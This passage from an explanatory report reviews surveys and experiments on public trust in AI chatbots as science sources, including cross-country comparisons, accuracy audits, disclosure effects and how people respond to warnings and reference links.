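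The ranking of the six sources is probably more reliable than the percentages, because the same people rated all of them. Chatbots could still rank somewhat too high, since the sample is made up of frequent users, who may rate them higher relative to the news than other people would.

### Trust in scientists in other countries

Much wider data exist on trust in science itself. Viktoria Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* and found average trust in scientists of 3.62 on a five-point scale. The German average for trust in science in 2023 was 3.58, which does not look unusual, although the international study used more questions. Those questions covered how competent, honest, well-meaning and open people consider scientists to be, and none were about AI.

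In October, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Umfrage* (2026) reported on a later global survey suggesting that trust in science had fallen since the pandemic. *Vertrauen in Wissenschaft sinkt weltweit* (2026) also describes a fall from a peak during the pandemic. In Switzerland, the share of people with high trust has held up, but the group with little or no trust has grown to about 8 per cent.

Schäfer and colleagues suggest that trust in science is a gateway to trust in generative AI. If so, a lasting decline in trust in science should hold back trust in generative AI. The next Swiss survey could provide a first check by repeating both questions in the same survey mode. It is due in 2028 if the team keeps surveying every three years.

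### Which results can be compared

| Country | Date | Mode | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | August 2023 | Telephone | Trust in programs such as ChatGPT in reproducing scientific content | 17% trust, 46% do not |
| Switzerland | June–July 2025 | Online and paper | Trust in science information from AI applications such as ChatGPT | 14% high, 47% low |
| UK | December 2025 | Online | Trust in the accuracy of AI chatbots on climate change and four other topics | 63–70% at least "somewhat", depending on the topic |
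| Germany | 2026 | Online | Sources of health information | 28% use generative AI |
| Germany | 2026 | Online | Reasons for using generative AI for health information | 6% name trustworthiness |

The German result from 2023 and the Swiss result from 2025 are the most comparable. In both surveys, respondents rated their general trust in AI as a source on science, using a five-point scale with a middle option. The averages were 2.55 and 2.50, a difference well within sampling error. This does not prove that trust stayed the same over the two years, because the country, survey mode and question wording all changed. If the Swiss were more sceptical than the Germans to begin with, the comparison could hide a rise in trust over time.

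The British result looks like an outlier partly because of the survey's answer scale. Enock and Margetts offered four answers from "not at all" to "very much", with no neutral middle, and counted "somewhat" as trust. Many people who chose the middle in Germany or Switzerland might have picked "somewhat" on the British scale. Adding the middle group to those who expressed trust gives 53 per cent in both countries, much nearer to the British range of 63 to 70 per cent. The large number of chatbot users in the British sample could account for some of the remaining gap.

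## What the results say about public understanding of AI

Schäfer and colleagues make three recommendations based on the 2023 results. Developers should improve how chatbots handle science. People should learn to judge these tools and use them well, an ability usually called AI literacy. And scientists, press officers and journalists who use AI in their work should say so, even though people may trust them less as a result.

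Schäfer and his colleagues call their results "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and leave open whether anyone should promote trust in these tools. Mede went a little further when the University of Zurich announced the Swiss results in 2025. He counted the public's "healthy skepticism" towards AI tools as part of the starting point for a responsible AI strategy. Whether the scepticism is healthy depends on how reliable the tools are and whether sceptical people check what they read, and neither barometer measured these things.

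### The disclosure dilemma

Schäfer and colleagues describe disclosure as a dilemma because people don't trust AI-generated content much but still expect communicators to tell them about it. Suppose a university press officer drafts a summary of a vaccine trial with ChatGPT, and the scientist who ran the trial corrects it. If the press office labels the text as AI-assisted, some readers will discount accurate information. If it doesn't and readers find out later, they may trust the university less next time.

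Long's *Disclosure Dilemma* cites experiments in which people judged identical health content differently depending on whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. The effect may be modest, however, since Wang and Huang found only a small loss of credibility when they pooled experiments on AI authorship in 2024. The German survey is also an uncertain guide to the press officer's case, because interviewers asked about programs that communicate science on their own. Readers may react differently to an AI label that also names the scientist who checked the text.

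### Schäfer's wider view

Schäfer had already reviewed the debate about ChatGPT and science communication in a 2023 essay. Supporters of the technology hoped it would help communicators find ideas and draft press releases, and that it would adapt explanations to each reader and let people ask their own questions. Critics worried about errors, bias, the use of AI to promote pseudoscience, and a large volume of content of mixed quality. They also feared a digital divide between people who can recognise a reliable answer and people who cannot.

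In 2025, Schäfer and other communication researchers reviewed their field's work on AI and found 35 studies in its three leading journals up to 2024. About 71 per cent dealt with communication about AI, such as news coverage and public opinion, and only 14 per cent with how people communicate with it. They called for more research on these conversations, on how AI affects the whole system through which science reaches the public, and on how AI changes the field's own theories and methods. They also noted that many studies measure trust, while literacy and skills get less attention.

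*Exploring Engagement With Complex Information* (Taddicken, Greussing and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experimental study of conversations with AI about science that Schäfer has since co-written. Talking to an AI improved Chinese participants' attitudes to genetically modified food. Personalising the conversation made it more persuasive only when the AI used both a participant's demographic details and their views of the risks, and mainly for people who already saw the risks favourably. Chatbots can therefore influence opinions on science, though people in China may respond to them differently from people in Germany or Switzerland.

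### What a low trust score may reflect

Low trust in chatbots doesn't necessarily show that people understand them, because it may come from a general unease about AI or a lack of experience with it rather than from knowing how chatbots fail.

Some evidence fits each explanation. HealthExec's *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI?* describes a survey of 1,762 people in the United States, in which those who said they knew more about AI were more sceptical of its medical use. The researchers suggest that these people may be more aware of AI's limits, but also that some of the worries, such as the belief that AI is too rigid to personalise care, may concern perceived rather than actual risks. We cannot tell which explanation is right from self-rated knowledge, because people can overestimate what they know.

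Inexperience may also affect trust. The ASCO Post's *Survey finds most people trust AI less than physicians* reports on two US surveys by researchers who think that encountering generative AI may make people more familiar with medical AI and readier to accept it. Experience could therefore increase trust and knowledge reduce it, although ChatGPT users in the surveys by Greussing's team generally both trusted it more and were more aware of its limits.

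Researchers could tell the explanations apart by testing what people know about chatbots and then asking them to predict how well one would do on different tasks. An informed sceptic should expect more mistakes in a list of references than in a basic explanation of photosynthesis. Someone who is generally uneasy about AI would probably give low ratings to both, and to unrelated uses such as weather forecasting. To test the role of inexperience, researchers could give a chatbot to a random half of a group of non-users for a few months and see whether their trust changes more than that of the other half.

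### Is the caution warranted?

Distrust is warranted when a source is too unreliable for the purpose at hand, and unwarranted when it leads people to reject good information. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) argues that generative AI is an "unsafe" source, so people can't gain knowledge by trusting it. Roughly, a source is unsafe if it could easily have given a false answer. A stopped clock is unsafe because someone who looks at it at the right moment gets the correct time only by luck.

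How easily chatbots go wrong is something researchers can measure. Powers Health's *AI gets a D when judging scientific medical claims* (2026) describes a study led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University, whose team asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 research claims was true or false. It was right about 80 per cent of the time. Guessing alone would give 50 per cent, so the team also corrected for luck. If a program can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

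*k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

A score of 80 per cent then means that *k* is 60 per cent. The team also asked ChatGPT each question ten times in identical words. For several claims it answered "true" five times and "false" five times, so a user would get the right answer only by luck, which is close to Pritchard's worry.

Chatbots were particularly weak at providing references. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes an audit in which researchers asked chatbots for ten scientific references on health questions. The median completeness score was 40 per cent, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. The errors included wrong authors, broken links and papers that did not exist. Global Relay's *Fake it ’til you make it*, which probably covers the same audit, reports that nearly half of the health answers were "problematic".

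Most German respondents in 2023 were concerned about sources, and these results support that concern. But audits take months to publish and AI models improve quickly, so the newest chatbots probably make fewer errors. An accuracy score also doesn't show how much people should trust a chatbot, since an 80 per cent chance of being right may be enough for someone curious about a fossil but not for someone choosing the dose of a drug.

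Even an accurate model may not help its users. mindbodygreen's *Having AI at Your Fingertips Doesn't Mean Better Medical Choices* describes a trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. On their own, the AI models identified the relevant conditions in nearly 95 per cent of cases. Participants who used the models were less likely to identify the conditions than those who did not, and no better at deciding where to seek care. This supports the call to teach people how to use the tools, since better models alone would not have made users as accurate as the models.

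### What people do with the answers

Scepticism protects people only if they act on it, which takes some effort now that AI answers appear in ordinary searches. Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 Google queries across seven countries for *Human Trust in AI Search* and found that 51 per cent of the health queries returned an AI-written answer.

A warning is one simple way to encourage caution. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 people a chatbot's answers to questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. More than half failed a check on whether they remembered the warning, but excluding them did not change the result. People's existing attitudes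 to chatbots were much more strongly linked to their ratings than the warning was.

The experiment suggests that a general warning does little for AI literacy. However, the chatbot's information was correct, so participants had no reason to reject it, and the experiment cannot show whether a warning helps people notice mistakes.

In February 2024 the same researchers gave 1,059 other people the information from either a chatbot or a human scientist. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They rated the information's credibility at 5.38 when it came from the scientist and 4.96 when it came from the chatbot, although its content was the same. Both chatbot scores are well above the midpoint of 4, whereas average trust in ChatGPT in the 2023 survey was below the midpoint of its scale. The two studies used different questions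 and samples, but people may distrust chatbots in general and still believe a particular answer.

Participants also found the information more objective when it appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once. This effect was about as large as that of having a scientist rather than a chatbot as the source. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which content also mattered. The 1,502 US adults in it trusted nurses more than AI but cared most about how intuitive the advice seemed. False advice can seem intuitive too, so this is a risky way to judge an answer. According to Consumer Reports, a 2025 study found that people often rate AI answers above doctors' answers even when the AI is less accurate.

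Li and Aral tested other cues with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers to nine questions on public issues, including vaccines and climate change, and rated how much they trusted them. Those who thought the text came from AI trusted it less on average than those who saw the same text presented as ordinary search results, but this difference did not hold in one robustness check.

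Adding reference links to AI answers raised trust equally whether the links were valid or invented. The effect was larger among people without a college degree, which fits Schäfer's worry about a digital divide. It was significant for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for those about vaccines, health care or climate change, so the evidence is weaker for science. Still, chatbots often got references wrong in the health audit, so opening the links is an obvious habit to teach.

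Teaching people how AI works may have less predictable effects. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's own explanation of AI search, which described its pros and cons but also said that high-quality web results reduce errors. On average, the explanation didn't change trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. Highlighting passages to show the model's confidence in them lowered trust, even when the highlights marked high confidence as well as low. Lower trust is therefore a poor measure of whether AI literacy has improved. A better measure would be whether people accept more correct answers and reject more false ones.

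Participants who reported more trust in the AI answers clicked on them more and spent less time evaluating them. This is a correlation, and it does not mean that sceptics are safe from bad advice. OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a French and Italian study in which people received flawed AI answers. The share who admitted they did not know fell from 44 to 3 per cent and accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent, while confidence more than doubled. These figures do not separate people who trusted AI from people who did not, but they show how readily people can accept an available answer instead of saying "I don't know".

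Many people also do not use a chatbot's main advantage, which is that they can question it. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari watched 30 adults evaluate science-related dilemmas with generative AI and with a search engine. According to Technion's *Who says that's true?*, everyone talked with the bot, but almost no one challenged it, asked for evidence or asked why it had chosen its sources. The sample is small, but questioning a bot in these ways involves specific skills that a course could teach.

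How much people know about AI may also affect whether they rely on it. Taddicken and colleagues summarise surveys in Germany and Israel in which generative AI appealed mainly to people who saw great benefits in it but knew little about its limits as a source of knowledge. The title of *When ignorance induces reliance* (2026), a paper on health decisions, suggests a similar link.

Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari used an online survey of about 800 people in Israel to test how AI answers change health decisions. *Using AI and Other Sources for Information Verification* (Bruns, 2026) reports the results from a conference talk. Participants made a decision about a health question, read real answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity, and decided again. The AI answers made no significant difference for those whose first decision agreed with the experts. Among the others, seeing answers that conflicted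 with each other more than doubled their ability to make an informed decision.

Bruns suggests that the conflict made people think harder, and that asking a chatbot for opposing answers may therefore be useful. AI literacy courses could teach this technique, which would be more practical than a general warning that chatbots make mistakes.
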